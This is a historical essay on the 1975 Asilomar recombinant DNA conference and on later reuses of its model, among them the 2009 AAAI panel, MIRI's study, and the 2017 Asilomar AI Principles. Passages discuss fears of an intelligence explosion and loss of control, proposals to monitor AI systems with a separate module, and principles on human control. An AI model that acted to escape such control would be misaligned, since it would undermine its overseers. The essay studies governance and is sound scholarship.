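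Hurlbut's argument depends on who defines the problem. If biologists decide that the problem with recombinant DNA is escaping bacteria, then they are the right people to solve it, and everyone else can only accept or reject their solution. If the question had been what people wanted genetic engineering to be for, biologists would have had no special authority. Blue and Hogan summarise a 2015 essay in which Hurlbut argues that the Asilomar model gets democracy wrong, because a society's shared ideas of the public good should shape its technologies, not just the people who stand to profit. They also cite Shobita Parthasarathy, writing in the same year, among the critics who see such meetings as missed opportunities to deal with social concerns democratically. Making Science Public's blog essay *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) compares the public in 1975 to an audience watching scientists perform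 their own responsibility.

Hurlbut also writes that the approach may win "public acquiescence" and protect scientists' autonomy in the short run, but that it has ended up producing "reactive distrust". People who could not help define the problem can only object once the work is under way, and they have little reason to trust assurances from those who left them out.

Public trust did not follow smoothly from the 1975 conference. Protesters at the 1977 Academy forum chanted "we will not be cloned". The Cambridge fire department once refused to enter Biogen's building after an alarm because it feared what was inside. Hardy writes in *Decoding the Great Recombinant DNA Debate* that many of the scientists involved regarded the controversy as among the most "anguished and bitter" in modern science.

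It is harder to show that excluding the public caused the distrust. Harvard's evasive newspaper notice and Clem's questions to Singer fit Hurlbut's account very well. Somerville fits it less well, because an alderman there asked how residents were supposed to feel about research that had frightened the scientists themselves five years earlier, which suggests that the scientists had alarmed people by speaking up. In Boston's Mission Hill district, residents distrusted the Genetics Institute partly because of a dispute unrelated to Asilomar, in which local hospitals had spent years trying to put a diesel power station next to their homes.

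By 1982 the mood in Cambridge had changed so much that no residents came to oppose Biogen's expansion. Residents had been given a formal say by then, as Hurlbut would recommend, but Biogen was also offering jobs and tax revenue that the city badly needed. His prediction is therefore plausible, but the Cambridge case does not settle it. His claim about who is entitled to define the problem does not depend on the prediction, and would still stand if everyone had trusted the scientists completely.

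### The rules, and whether anyone needed them

Defenders of the conference can fairly say that it produced much more than many other meetings about dangerous technology. Making Science Public compares the 1975 statement to a promise, which NIH was then able to turn into a binding rule, and traces today's system of biosafety levels to it.

Scientists did not always follow the rules. Yi describes a breach at the University of California, San Francisco, where Axel Ullrich was trying to clone the rat insulin gene. In January 1977 he began using a plasmid called pBR322, which NIH had approved but not yet certified, wrongly thinking that approval was enough. The scientists there learned of the mistake on 4 February but kept working with the clones into March, and later destroyed them. They then published a similar experiment using a certified plasmid. They had finished it only three weeks after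 the certification, so some people suspected that they had not done it as described. An observer in Boyer's laboratory at the time found that among the young scientists racing to clone insulin, "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

Other scientists in the race changed their plans to comply. Walter Gilbert of Harvard took his experiments to a P4 laboratory at Porton Down, the British biological warfare research centre. Boyer did not want to work in a P4 laboratory, so in February 1977 he arranged for chemists to synthesise an insulin gene. A synthetic gene with a known sequence could not bring in a hidden virus, so it avoided the strict rules for natural animal DNA. Genentech produced human insulin by this method in 1978. Yi treats this as a way round the regulations, but the regulations also seem to have pushed researchers towards safer designs, as the scientists at Asilomar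 had wanted.

The feared harms did not appear. Scientists tested some of the supposedly risky experiments in a maximum-security laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, with reassuring results, and NIH began relaxing its guidelines in late 1978. Harvard never used its P3 laboratory for recombinant DNA and turned the space into offices. The absence of harm does not clearly support the story of successful self-regulation, because containment may have prevented an accident or there may have been very little danger in the first place. The Fort Detrick experiments favour the second explanation.

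James Watson soon regretted supporting the moratorium and criticized it for years. At the 1975 conference he heckled, "we can't even measure the fucking risks!" *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, a history of the European side of the controversy, describes his campaign "in defense of DNA" against any legislation. In 1981 he and John Tooze published a 600-page collection of documents from the affair. They presented it as impartial, but it clearly reflected their own view that the scientists had frightened the public for nothing and then spent years dealing with the consequences. Berg may also have had doubts. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) opens with him declining to say whether he regretted speaking out.

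The restrictions hurt some scientists more than others. Mertz gave up an experiment that might have made her reputation, while Cohen and Boyer went ahead with plasmids and became the legal inventors of the technique. Stanley Falkow, who worked on bacterial plasmids, complained that the organisers had put the strictest prohibitions on people who worked with microorganisms. Scientists in Cambridge lost time to competitors elsewhere.

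But Watson's complaint relies heavily on hindsight. In February 1975, as his own heckle implied, nobody had done the experiments that would show whether the fears were justified. NIH kept its original guidelines for about two and a half years, then loosened them as evidence came in, much as the organisers had intended. That seems a reasonable length of time to restrict research while finding out. The complaint would be stronger if the scientists had kept the restrictions after the danger had receded, but they plainly did not.

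### Three versions of 1975

Campos, who helped organise the fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, described in his welcome address three competing ways of remembering the original (Cernea Clark, 2025, *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*). Some people remember it as a model of self-governance and ethical responsibility, others as a needless disruption that damaged science and scientists, and still others as an elitist and self-serving attempt to escape regulation and oversight.

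The claim that scientists were trying to escape regulation fits the years after 1976 better than it fits the conference. In 1974 the scientists themselves asked NIH to consider writing guidelines. In 1977, when Congress wanted to turn those guidelines into law and extend them to companies, leading scientists worked hard to prevent it. Critics who treat the two periods as one make the scientists at the conference look more cynical than they were.

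Some of their objections remain strong even so. Nobody has given a good reason for not telling most of the participants about the patent. The small number of qualified biologists does not justify inviting so few people from outside research, especially since a group of Cambridge residents came to understand the issues in a few months. The narrow agenda is easier to defend, because it probably made the safety rules possible, but it means the conference offers no example of scientists settling questions about weapons, human genetic engineering or who should benefit from a technology. Hurlbut's argument about who gets to define the problem also remains strong, because a good safety record is not evidence against it.

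## 2000 to 2015: the model is reused, and AI researchers take it up

By 2000 several of the people behind the 1975 conference doubted that anyone could repeat it. That February Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers who had spoken there, brought some fifty people back to Asilomar for three days to discuss whether scientists could still reach such an agreement, and whether they should. In the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Lessons of Asilomar for Today's Science*, an extract from a 2015 opinion piece, Capron recalls a consensus that the original had succeeded only because its organisers had narrowed the questions to safety. The historian Soraya de Chadarevian wrote in 2005 that even admirers of the 1975 process agreed that it had depended on unique conditions and that scientists could not easily repeat it for gene therapy or stem cell research.

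The biggest change since 1975 was in funding. Most researchers had then depended on government grants, but by 2000 companies with millions of dollars at stake drove much of the field. Krieger (2000), in *Genetic researchers cite specter of profits*, reported on the reunion for the San Jose Mercury News. Five months before the reunion, an 18-year-old, Jesse Gelsinger, had died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The director of the institute that developed the therapy had also founded a company that helped to finance the institute. Medical centres then told NIH about 691 serious adverse effects in gene therapy experiments, and a congressman's review found that 652 of the reports were late. Fredrickson complained that companies were hiding unfavourable results as "proprietary", and Singer admitted that the scientists of 1975 had not foreseen venture capital. They slightly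 understated the commercial interest of that time, since Stanford had applied for its patent before the 1975 conference. The reunion produced no formal statement.

Other scientists borrowed the model anyway. In March 2010 nearly 200 experts spent five days at Asilomar discussing climate engineering, which includes schemes to cool the planet by making it reflect more sunlight. Law professor Hank Greely lists their five recommendations in Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars*: promote collective benefit, establish responsibility and liability, do research openly and cooperatively, keep evaluating it, and involve the public and obtain its consent. These are much vaguer than the 1975 rules, which specified precautions for experiments such as cloning frog DNA. A climate scientist could not use the 2010 list to tell whether a particular field test was acceptable.

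Climate engineering also fits the 1975 approach badly because people object to more than its physical hazards. Schäfer and Low (2014), in *Asilomar moments*, argue that even small field tests with negligible environmental effects need additional governance, because they raise concerns beyond each experiment's immediate impact. Better containment would not resolve concerns about where the research is leading.

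The next reuse of the model concerned changes to human heredity. In January 2015 the biochemist Jennifer Doudna and four colleagues held a one-day meeting in Napa, California, on new methods of editing genes, especially CRISPR-Cas9, which had made editing cheaper, faster and more accurate. Greely, who attended, describes the meeting in Stanford Law School's *Of Science, CRISPR-Cas9, and Asilomar* (2015). It led to an article in *Science* signed by eighteen people, sixteen of them scientists, including Baltimore and Berg. The eighteen wanted to "strongly discourage" anyone from making babies with edited genomes while scientists and governments discussed the implications. Greely agreed, but thought the group was concentrating on the least pressing problem. He argued that hardly any parents would need the technique, while edited insects and algae could change the biosphere much sooner.

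Baltimore then chaired the planning committee for an international summit in Washington that December. It was devoted to human genetic engineering, which he had kept off the agenda in 1975. He explains in Issues in Science and Technology's *Why We Need a Summit on Human Gene Editing* that the planners left out plants and animals to keep the discussion focused. The summit was much more open than the 1975 meeting, since anyone could watch it live online and participants posted about it as it went on. The organisers concluded that it would be irresponsible to proceed with any clinical use of heritable editing, according to the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018). But Baltimore said they had declined to call this a ban or a moratorium, as Xconomy's *Gene Edit Summit Leaders Stop Shy Of Call To Ban Germline Changes* reported.

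Greely defines an "Asilomar" as a process in which scientists call for a moratorium on their own research and then meet to sort out the issues. He counts the 2010 climate conference, although it hardly fits that definition. He does not mention AI, whose researchers had met at Asilomar a year before the climate scientists did.

### The 2009 AI panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a study of AI's long-term effects on society. He chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University.

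They were responding partly to dramatic predictions. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good had described an "intelligence explosion", in which smart machines would design even smarter ones. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, later popularised the "Singularity", a moment when people create machines more intelligent than themselves and change becomes so rapid that the human era ends. Ray Kurzweil, a technologist, welcomed this and expected it to bring great wealth and much longer lives. In the New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), Horvitz compared such ideas to the Rapture and said AI researchers would have had to make some kind of statement about them sooner or later.

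The chairs deliberately imitated the 1975 meeting. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from a later talk, Selman described their meeting as "modeled after" the one on recombinant DNA. The New York Times also reported that the group had chosen Asilomar to evoke the earlier event. But in the chairs' own report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) wrote that they had picked the site mainly because it was "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting", and also for its symbolism. They wanted to show the same social responsibility as the biologists, and to write something as crisp and readable as the 1975 report.

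The panel had 25 members, including the chairs. Among them were Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University, the machine learning researcher Andrew Ng, and Sebastian Thrun, known for his work on self-driving cars. Horvitz and Selman described the members as leading AI researchers. The panel assessed the predictions of Vinge and Kurzweil, but neither was a member.

The members talked by phone and email from mid-2008 and then met at Asilomar, almost certainly on 21–22 February 2009, a Saturday and Sunday. The caption of a group photograph on AAAI's page about the panel gives those dates and names nineteen attendees. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*, on Horvitz's website, gives the same dates, and *Smart machines* (2009), an article in New Scientist, describes a weekend meeting. The New York Times gave the date as 25 February, a Wednesday.

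The meeting was private. Attendees began discussing it with other scientists and reporters only in July, when the chairs and six members gave an hour-long public briefing at the IJCAI conference in Pasadena, listed in the programme as *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009). The privacy was an odd departure from the 1975 model. Berg told Grace, in an interview for her study of the 1975 conference, that reporters had been important to its success because without them it might have looked like "a secretive meeting of scientists". He also warned, in the same New York Times article about the AI panel, that scientists should engage the public before opinions harden, as had happened with genetically modified food.

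### What the AI researchers concluded

Horvitz and Selman divided the panel into three subgroups and published interim findings in August 2009.

David McAllester led the subgroup on the pace of AI and fears of losing control of it. The subgroup reviewed earlier writing about an intelligence explosion. The panel as a whole was sceptical of an intelligence explosion, the Singularity, and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. Panel members did see value in research on verifying how complex systems would behave, to reduce unexpected behaviour. Some also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and work out how likely its different versions were.

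The subgroup nevertheless advised scientists to tell the public that these radical outcomes were unlikely, and to explain "the overall comfort of scientists in this realm". It wanted to turn attention to shorter-term problems and the good that AI could do. Its members had reason to think the radical outcomes were not imminent, but the panel's subject was the long term, and some panel members were asking for research into how likely the outcomes were. It would have been more sensible to do that research before reassuring people. The biologists in 1975 also lacked data, and they chose to be careful until they had some.

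A second subgroup, under Milind Tambe, dealt with nearer-term problems. Its members wanted more research on protecting privacy, on passing control between people and machines, and on systems that could explain their reasoning and uncertainties. They also worried that criminals and hostile governments might one day use malware that learned about a person over a long period and then secretly did something costly. The chairs knew of no such attacks, but wanted researchers to start on defences before there were any. The New York Times gave another example from the discussions, a speech synthesiser that a criminal could use to impersonate someone.

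David Waltz led the third subgroup, on ethics and law. Its members asked who would be liable when an autonomous system caused harm that nobody had foreseen, and whether existing law was adequate for machines that made or advised on decisions about medical treatment or weapons targeting. They also discussed machines that appear to have feelings. Horvitz had built an experimental system that asked patients about their symptoms, and when a mother said her child had diarrhoea, its on-screen face replied, "Oh no, sorry to hear that." A doctor told him it was wonderful that the system responded to emotion, because "I have no time for that."

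Liability had frightened the biologists in 1975, but the AI researchers treated it as a subject for further study. They recommended bringing in legal scholars, ethicists and psychologists, who would have been more useful on the panel itself.

The press coverage made the panel seem more alarmed than it was. The New York Times headline was about scientists worrying that machines might outsmart people, and the article opened with their debate over limits on research. Further down, it reported that they had generally discounted the possibility of a highly centralised superintelligence. Mitchell said he had arrived thinking the pessimists and the Singularity enthusiasts were both far off. The meeting made him want to speak out more, particularly about the vast amounts of personal data companies and others were collecting.

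### How far the comparison with 1975 went

Horvitz and Selman said the two meetings shared an ideal of social responsibility and the wish for a readable report, but that "the symbolism stops there". The biologists had met urgently, during a moratorium. By 2009, AI had progressed steadily for decades, and many researchers found the pace somewhat disappointing. Some panel members thought the urgency came from people outside the field, who were reading books about the Singularity and waiting for a film.

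The biologists' moratorium meant that they had to reach an agreement before they could resume their experiments, whereas AI researchers had no moratorium and did not have to wait for the 2009 panel to finish. The panel did not sort research into levels of risk or specify precautions, and AAAI had no equivalent of NIH to enforce such rules.

According to its page on the panel, AAAI originally planned for members to consider guidelines for research and policies that might constrain autonomous systems, and McAllester's subgroup had "Guidelines" in its title. By August the title no longer included the word, and the interim report contained no guidelines. Horvitz also told the New York Times that researchers might do some work in a high-security laboratory, a form of containment, but the interim report does not include that idea either.

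The chairs had promised a final report but do not seem to have produced one. A book on the Singularity reprinted their findings three years later, still under the title *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012).

The panel had one lasting result, a permanent study of AI at Stanford. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, explains that he proposed it because the subjects had been too large for a single study. A standing committee would recruit a new panel every five years to assess AI's effects and publish a report. The suggested topics are broader than the 2009 findings and include loss of control, which Horvitz wanted people to study even if fears about it were unwarranted. He thought research could either show that the feared outcomes were infeasible or help prevent them. This was more open-minded than the 2009 advice. A series of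 reports also suits a slowly changing field better than a single weekend does, but the Stanford study, like the panel, could only advise.

### Whether the 1975 conference reduced any risk

By 2015 people who worried about advanced AI were also citing the 1975 Asilomar conference as a precedent. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, wanted to check whether accounts of the conference were accurate. Katja Grace, a MIRI researcher, read the histories and contemporary documents and interviewed Berg, Baltimore and George Church, a Harvard geneticist who had not attended but had worked in the field since about that time. She also interviewed Alexander Berger of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, about why preparing for AI might look unpromising. MIRI cautioned that nobody had independently checked her conclusions. She relied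 heavily on the memories of Berg and Baltimore, who had helped organise the conference and had reason to think well of it, but she also drew on Sheldon Krimsky's critical history.

Grace first asked whether the two cases were alike in the ways that made AI safety work seem unlikely to succeed. Her comparison describes AI as of 2015.

| Feature | Recombinant DNA in 1975 | AI safety in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
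| Novelty of the danger | New organisms, but partly familiar hazards such as infection | Greater, with possibilities such as government by non-humans |
| Support from leading scientists | Strong, though some disagreed | Weaker; AI researchers rarely led the work |
| Complexity of the prediction | Speculative, and needed several kinds of expertise | About as speculative |
| Usefulness of the precautions if the danger was not real | Low, except for better laboratory safety | Mixed |
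| Chance to learn from mistakes | Limited, since nobody could easily recall an escaped organism | Limited, since a mistake could be catastrophic |
| Time before the expected danger | Almost none; scientists were ready to do the experiments | Usually fifteen years or more |

The last row is the most important. Baltimore told Grace that the participants had spent little time on dangers more than five years away, because they had enough to do with what was already possible. He also knew of nobody who had predicted the sudden arrival of easy gene splicing. Grace found almost no evidence that the conference had tried to prepare for distant dangers. The conference is therefore not evidence that scientists can prepare for a danger decades in advance, which many people working on AI safety were trying to do.

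She then distinguished three kinds of success that admirers of the conference tend to confuse. The organisers mostly achieved their intermediate goals, the practical steps they had planned. Scientists observed the moratorium, reached an agreement and developed weakened bacteria, and NIH wrote guidelines that it later relaxed. Grace warned that people remember these steps because they mattered, so their success is not surprising.

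Her claim that private companies always followed the guidelines is less well supported. It rests largely on Baltimore's recollection that everyone in industry obeyed them. Fredrickson was much less sure when Senator Kennedy asked him about it in 1977.

The conference was ultimately meant to prevent harm from recombinant organisms. Since there turned out to be almost no danger, it probably prevented no harm. Grace does not treat this as proof that the scientists were wrong to act. A small chance of a very large disaster can justify precautions, and many of the scientists may have thought all along that the experiments were probably safe.

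Grace then considers two versions of what would have happened if the danger had been real. In the first, the experiments look just as they did in 1975 but are about as dangerous as anyone then thought plausible. The precautions would have helped somewhat, although the weakened bacteria later proved hardier than their designers had believed.

How much this would have mattered depends on the harm. Suppose a dangerous organism escapes about once a month, and better laboratory practice halves the rate. If each escape causes a brief stomach ache, the precautions are a success because the public suffers half as many outbreaks. If a single escape would destroy civilisation, the same precautions are nearly useless because they only extend the average wait for disaster from one month to two. People who fear that AI could cause human extinction are worried about the second kind of case, where cutting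 the number of accidents is not enough.

In the second version, the scientists look more closely and find the danger much worse than they had thought. They could have moved many experiments into stricter categories, and at the real conference they did defer a few altogether. Grace is unsure whether they would have stopped a large part of the field. Some participants believed that nobody should ever constrain science, and many wanted to get back to work and avoid outside regulation. They also tended to think their own experiments were safer than other people's. Pollack, whose phone call to Berg had started the affair, told an interviewer that he would probably have explained away the danger if the work had been his own.

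The agreement in 1975 may also have been weaker than the vote suggested. Cohen later said scientists at the conference had been afraid to speak their minds, and Boyer called it "a nightmare". Both had an interest in the technique, and Cohen himself felt able to vote against the statement. But if others kept quiet, a near-unanimous show of hands is poor evidence of what they thought about the risk.

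Grace found some benefits that did not depend on the danger being real. Berg and Church both consider better laboratory safety one of the conference's most important results. Biologists without training in handling microbes had been entering the field, and the new rules required them to learn it. There may also have been a drawback, since Baltimore thinks worry about engineered weapons drew attention away from natural germs, which he considers more promising as weapons.

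Grace draws modest conclusions for AI. The 1975 case shows that academic scientists can take an unlikely and unproven danger seriously, at least when it is immediate, and that informal pressure can sustain a voluntary pause for a few months. It helped that NIH paid for most of the research and that the field was small. Grace cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who suspected that a voluntary consensus would be harder for scientists to reach today because competition and commercial pressure had grown.

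MIRI deserves credit for publishing a study that gives its own cause so little support. The strongest evidence for the usual account of the 1975 conference concerns its intermediate goals, which matter to AI only if the danger is real and similar steps would reduce it. The conference never had to show that its own steps reduced a real danger.

### Puerto Rico, 2015

In 2015, the Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico, two years before its own meeting at Asilomar. Selman, who had helped write the earlier, reassuring report, spoke there about why concern had grown since 2009.

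Selman recalled that the 2009 panel had seen a need for careful study but no great urgency. The warnings had come from outside AI, and the researchers thought them alarmist and perhaps overhyped. Five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically.

Selman thought the main reason was that machines were at last starting to see and hear. For decades, researchers had built reasoning and planning programs on the assumption that something else would supply a description of the world. Even Stanley, the self-driving car Thrun's team built in 2005, drove "blind", as Selman put it. Once perception began to work, researchers could connect it to their existing methods. He expected the combination to transform AI.

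Much of this came from deep learning, which trains networks of simple connected units on large amounts of data. Researchers had worked out the core ideas in the mid-1980s, but needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data to make them work well. Selman also pointed to commercial investment by companies such as Google, Facebook and Baidu, on a scale new to the field. He still saw large gaps. One of his examples was the sentence "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam." A person knows at once that the table was made of Styrofoam, but Selman was not sure when a machine would.

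Selman acknowledged that the field had not predicted the success of deep learning and that many researchers had given up on neural networks. This considerably weakens the 2009 panel's reassurance. Its members were as well qualified as anyone to judge the state of AI, but a few years later the field was moving faster than its own experts had expected, and the panel had even less basis for its confidence about the much longer term.

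He did not think AI researchers should copy the 1975 rules. The biologists had faced immediate risks from particular experiments and could reduce them by containing some experiments and banning others. He suggested that AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but that restricting the underlying technology would be much harder. Face recognition already existed, and driverless cars and automated trading both needed systems that could act on their own.

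Selman preferred to build safeguards into the AI systems themselves. Researchers might prove mathematically that a system would stay within certain limits, although this was hard for environments that nobody could fully describe in advance. They might also build a separate AI module to monitor a system while it ran. Both ideas needed research before anyone could adopt them. Selman said that more of his colleagues now believed human-level AI was approaching, but that they had "no consensus on what should be done."

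## January 2017: how the 23 AI principles were written and what they say

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held its second AI conference at Asilomar in January 2017, two years after its first, in Puerto Rico. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, had founded FLI in 2014 with Meia Chita-Tegmark, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Viktoriya Krakovna, a Harvard graduate student. Tegmark tells the story from the organisers' side in *Life 3.0* (2017), a book about the future of AI. In Puerto Rico, the organisers had wanted researchers to stop arguing about how worried to be and agree on projects they could start. Elon Musk gave $10 million for this work. About 300 teams applied, asking for roughly ten times as much in total, and 37 won grants.

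The grant winners first presented their research at a two-day workshop at Asilomar. The main conference, Beneficial AI 2017, began with a reception on Thursday 5 January and ended at lunchtime on Sunday 8 January. It produced the 23 Asilomar AI Principles.

### Who came and who paid

*Beneficial AI 2017*, by FLI's media director (Conn, 2017), lists 156 attendees, and the group photograph shows one more person, whom the caption doesn't identify. *Tech Leaders establish 23 Principles for ensuring Beneficial A.I* (IIIM, 2017), from an Icelandic AI institute whose director attended, gives the number as 150. The meeting was therefore about the same size as the 1975 conference. One later critique gives a figure of more than 1,000, which is wrong and may come from confusing attendees with people who signed the principles afterwards.

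Companies had a much larger presence than in 1975. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman came from DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google had bought. Larry Page and Eric Schmidt came from Google itself. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei came from OpenAI, then a new non-profit. Yann LeCun worked for Facebook and Andrew Ng for the Chinese company Baidu. The academics included Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. FLI also invited economists, philosophers, lawyers, campaigners from Human Rights Watch and the American Civil Liberties Union, and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt.

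This group was broader than the one molecular biologists assembled in 1975, but FLI still chose everyone in it. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who attended because of his blog, reports in *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) that most participants were American or European. Some had good connections to their own governments, but they realised during the meeting that they lacked similar contacts among Chinese and Russian AI researchers, a serious gap for people hoping to prevent an international arms race.

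The 2017 sponsors were Musk, Tallinn, the investor Alexander Tamas, a charity called the Open Philanthropy Project, and the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines. Public agencies had paid for the 1975 conference. Musk and Tallinn also spoke on the main panel about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Many attendees held grants that some of the sponsors had funded, so a good number of those who endorsed more money for research on beneficial AI were already receiving it. Slate Star Codex describes speakers winning applause for "breaking the taboo" on AI safety, after which people talked about their lucrative grants. The grants had also brought researchers into a subject that some had been afraid to work on. One speaker told of a postdoctoral researcher who hid an interest in AI safety from a professor, and later found that the professor was hiding the same interest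 from everyone else.

FLI was less secretive at Asilomar than it had been in Puerto Rico, where it banned journalists and forbade participants to reveal who had said what. It asked Asilomar attendees to respect a "FrieNDA", a pun on "NDA", or non-disclosure agreement. FLI would post only the slides and videos that speakers had approved, which it expected to be almost all of them, and it discouraged attendees from reporting other people's remarks. Anyone can therefore watch most of the talks, but participants argued over the wording of the principles in small groups, and only a few have described those arguments.

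### Was FLI copying 1975?

The name and place naturally suggest that FLI was staging a new version of the recombinant DNA conference. In Wired that February, Cade Metz began with the geneticists of 1975 and then turned to "another group of scientists" who had gathered at Asilomar to consider a similar problem.

The organisers did not describe it that way. Tegmark calls the meeting "the Puerto Rico sequel", and his chapter about it never mentions 1975. Conn also calls it a sequel to Puerto Rico, as does CSER (2017), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, England, whose three founders all took part. Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers' account of how they wrote the principles, does not mention the precedent either. In 2009, by contrast, Horvitz and Selman had openly discussed the symbolism of the site.

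The organisers must still have known about the 1975 conference. Horvitz and Selman both sat on the scientific organising committee, although Horvitz is not on the list of attendees. Katja Grace, who had written the study of the 1975 conference for MIRI, spoke at the workshop. Someone very likely thought of the parallel when FLI chose the venue or named the principles, but that is an inference, and there is no direct evidence that FLI took anything from the earlier procedure.

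The two meetings also had different purposes. AI researchers had no moratorium to end, so the 2017 meeting was not an "Asilomar" by Greely's definition in the Stanford Law School essay. FLI said it wanted to find out the AI community's "shared vision for AI", "should it exist". Surveys were a sensible way to do that, and the drafting was largely a series of surveys.

### From a long list to a final survey

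Lucas Perry of FLI began by collecting opinions from recent reports on AI, including those from the White House, the engineers' professional body IEEE, and the One Hundred Year Study at Stanford, which Horvitz had started after the 2009 panel. The FLI team then grouped similar opinions, cut what Tegmark calls "redundant bureaucratic verbiage", and added some influential views that people had expressed only in talks or informally. A month before the conference, FLI sent the list to the participants, who suggested changes and new principles, and FLI revised it heavily.

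At Asilomar, small groups discussed the principles that interested them most. They proposed improvements and new principles, and in several cases produced competing versions of the same one. The programme had two breakout sessions of two hours each. Even if the groups had split all four hours equally among the final 23 principles, they would have had about ten minutes for each.

Alexander found it hilarious to watch "a bunch of geniuses debate generic platitudes". At his own table, a Harvard philosophy professor explained the moral idea behind each suggestion and led the group to an answer that seemed obviously correct in hindsight. Other tables had a harder time. Some people rolled their eyes at the exercise, while others became so involved that, by one report, they nearly came to blows. People rarely get that angry about platitudes, so they must have cared about some of the wording or been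 fighting over stronger versions that were later dropped.

FLI finally surveyed all attendees on each version of each principle. The organisers kept only principles that at least 90% of attendees agreed with, and some received more than 97% support. They then passed round a sign-up sheet, on which most participants endorsed the whole list.

Tegmark writes that the level of consensus "allowed us to set a high bar", which implies that the organisers chose the 90% threshold after seeing the results. That gave them some control over the list, since a slightly different threshold would have changed it. One principle that just missed was "consciousness caution", under which people should avoid strong assumptions about whether advanced AI would have, or need, consciousness or feelings. FLI rewrote it many times and replaced "consciousness" with "subjective experience" in the last version, but it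 still reached only 88%. It was one of Tegmark's favourites, and the organisers could have set the threshold at 85% if they had wanted to protect their own ideas.

### What a 90% threshold does

A principle needed support from at least 90% of the people who answered the survey. Neither Tegmark nor FLI's account of the process gives the number who voted, but if all 156 named attendees did, a principle needed 141 supporters and 16 people could block it. Those 16 could have opposite objections, with some rejecting the principle as too strict and others as too weak.

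This makes specific wording risky. Imagine that 98 of 100 people agree that companies should test powerful AI systems for safety. A drafter then adds three details: the testers must come from outside the company, the company must publish the results, and it must wait for them before releasing the system. Each detail loses four different supporters. Adding only one would leave 94, which is enough, but adding all three leaves 86, and the principle fails. If the drafter removes the details, support returns to 98, but those supporters can still disagree about what "test" means.

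All 23 principles could also have passed without a single voter agreeing with the whole list. If ten of every 100 voters had objected to each principle, there would have been 230 objections, enough for every voter to have disliked two. The actual number of objections was lower, because some principles had far fewer than ten objectors per 100 voters and most people were willing to sign the list.

The 90% threshold favoured vague wording in 2017 mainly because attendees voted on each principle separately and could reject one without delaying anyone's research. A high threshold does not always prevent definite rules. The 1975 statement contained dozens of them and would probably have cleared 90% too, since about five people in a room of roughly 150 opposed it. But the biologists voted on the whole document, so nobody could strike out one unwelcome rule and keep the rest, and they needed an agreement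 to end their moratorium.

Some of the support for the principles came with reservations. In the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview*, Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, says he was "a little bit torn" about signing. He approved of the list's spirit, but he had concerns about the wording of many of the principles and thought the list failed to show which ones mattered most. Asked about principle 19, on not assuming limits to what AI can do, he replied "I agree!" but said it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI might arrive very soon. He thought that idea distracted people from unemployment and from terrorists who might misuse AI.

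Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, also signed. He told the Future of Life Institute that safety researchers should assume AI "will become maximally capable" and prepare for it. A survey would count both Weld and Yampolskiy as in favour of the same sentence, though they disagreed about what people should do.

Aguirre thought the looseness was useful. When Gizmodo asked him about the phrase "beneficial intelligence" in principle 1, he said, "We hope people will interpret it in many ways." He mainly wanted developers to think about the consequences of their tools as well as making them faster and stronger. That is a reasonable way to start a discussion, and Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) called the principles "aspirational goals" and material for debate. But with such loose wording, the 90% figure measures how many people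 could find an acceptable reading of each principle, which is weak evidence that they agreed on a course of action. Alexander made a similar point about the whole conference, which he thought had created a general belief that everyone valued AI safety research, in a way "not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed".

### The 23 principles

The full text, in Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), has three groups.

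| Group | Principle | In brief |
|---|---|---|
| Research issues | 1. Research goal | AI research should aim for "beneficial intelligence", not "undirected intelligence" |
| | 2. Research funding | Investment in AI should come with money for research on making it beneficial, including its law, economics and ethics |
| | 3. Science-policy link | Researchers and policy-makers should have a healthy exchange |
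| | 4. Research culture | Researchers and developers should have a culture of cooperation, trust and transparency |
| | 5. Race avoidance | Teams should cooperate so that they do not cut corners on safety |
| Ethics and values | 6. Safety | Systems should be safe and secure for as long as they operate, verifiably so where feasible |
| | 7. Failure transparency | If a system causes harm, people should be able to find out why |
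| | 8. Judicial transparency | A system involved in a court's decision should give an explanation that a competent human authority can check |
| | 9. Responsibility | Designers and builders have a responsibility to shape the moral consequences of advanced AI |
| | 10. Value alignment | Highly autonomous systems should have goals and behaviour that reliably match human values |
| | 11. Human values | Systems should be compatible with dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity |
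| | 12. Personal privacy | People should have a right to see and control the data they generate |
| | 13. Liberty and privacy | The use of AI on personal data must not unreasonably reduce people's liberty |
| | 14. Shared benefit | AI should help and empower as many people as possible |
| | 15. Shared prosperity | All of humanity should share in the wealth that AI creates |
| | 16. Human control | Humans should decide which decisions, if any, to hand over to AI |
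| | 17. Non-subversion | Control of very advanced AI should improve the civic processes a healthy society needs, not subvert them |
| | 18. AI arms race | There should be no arms race in lethal autonomous weapons |
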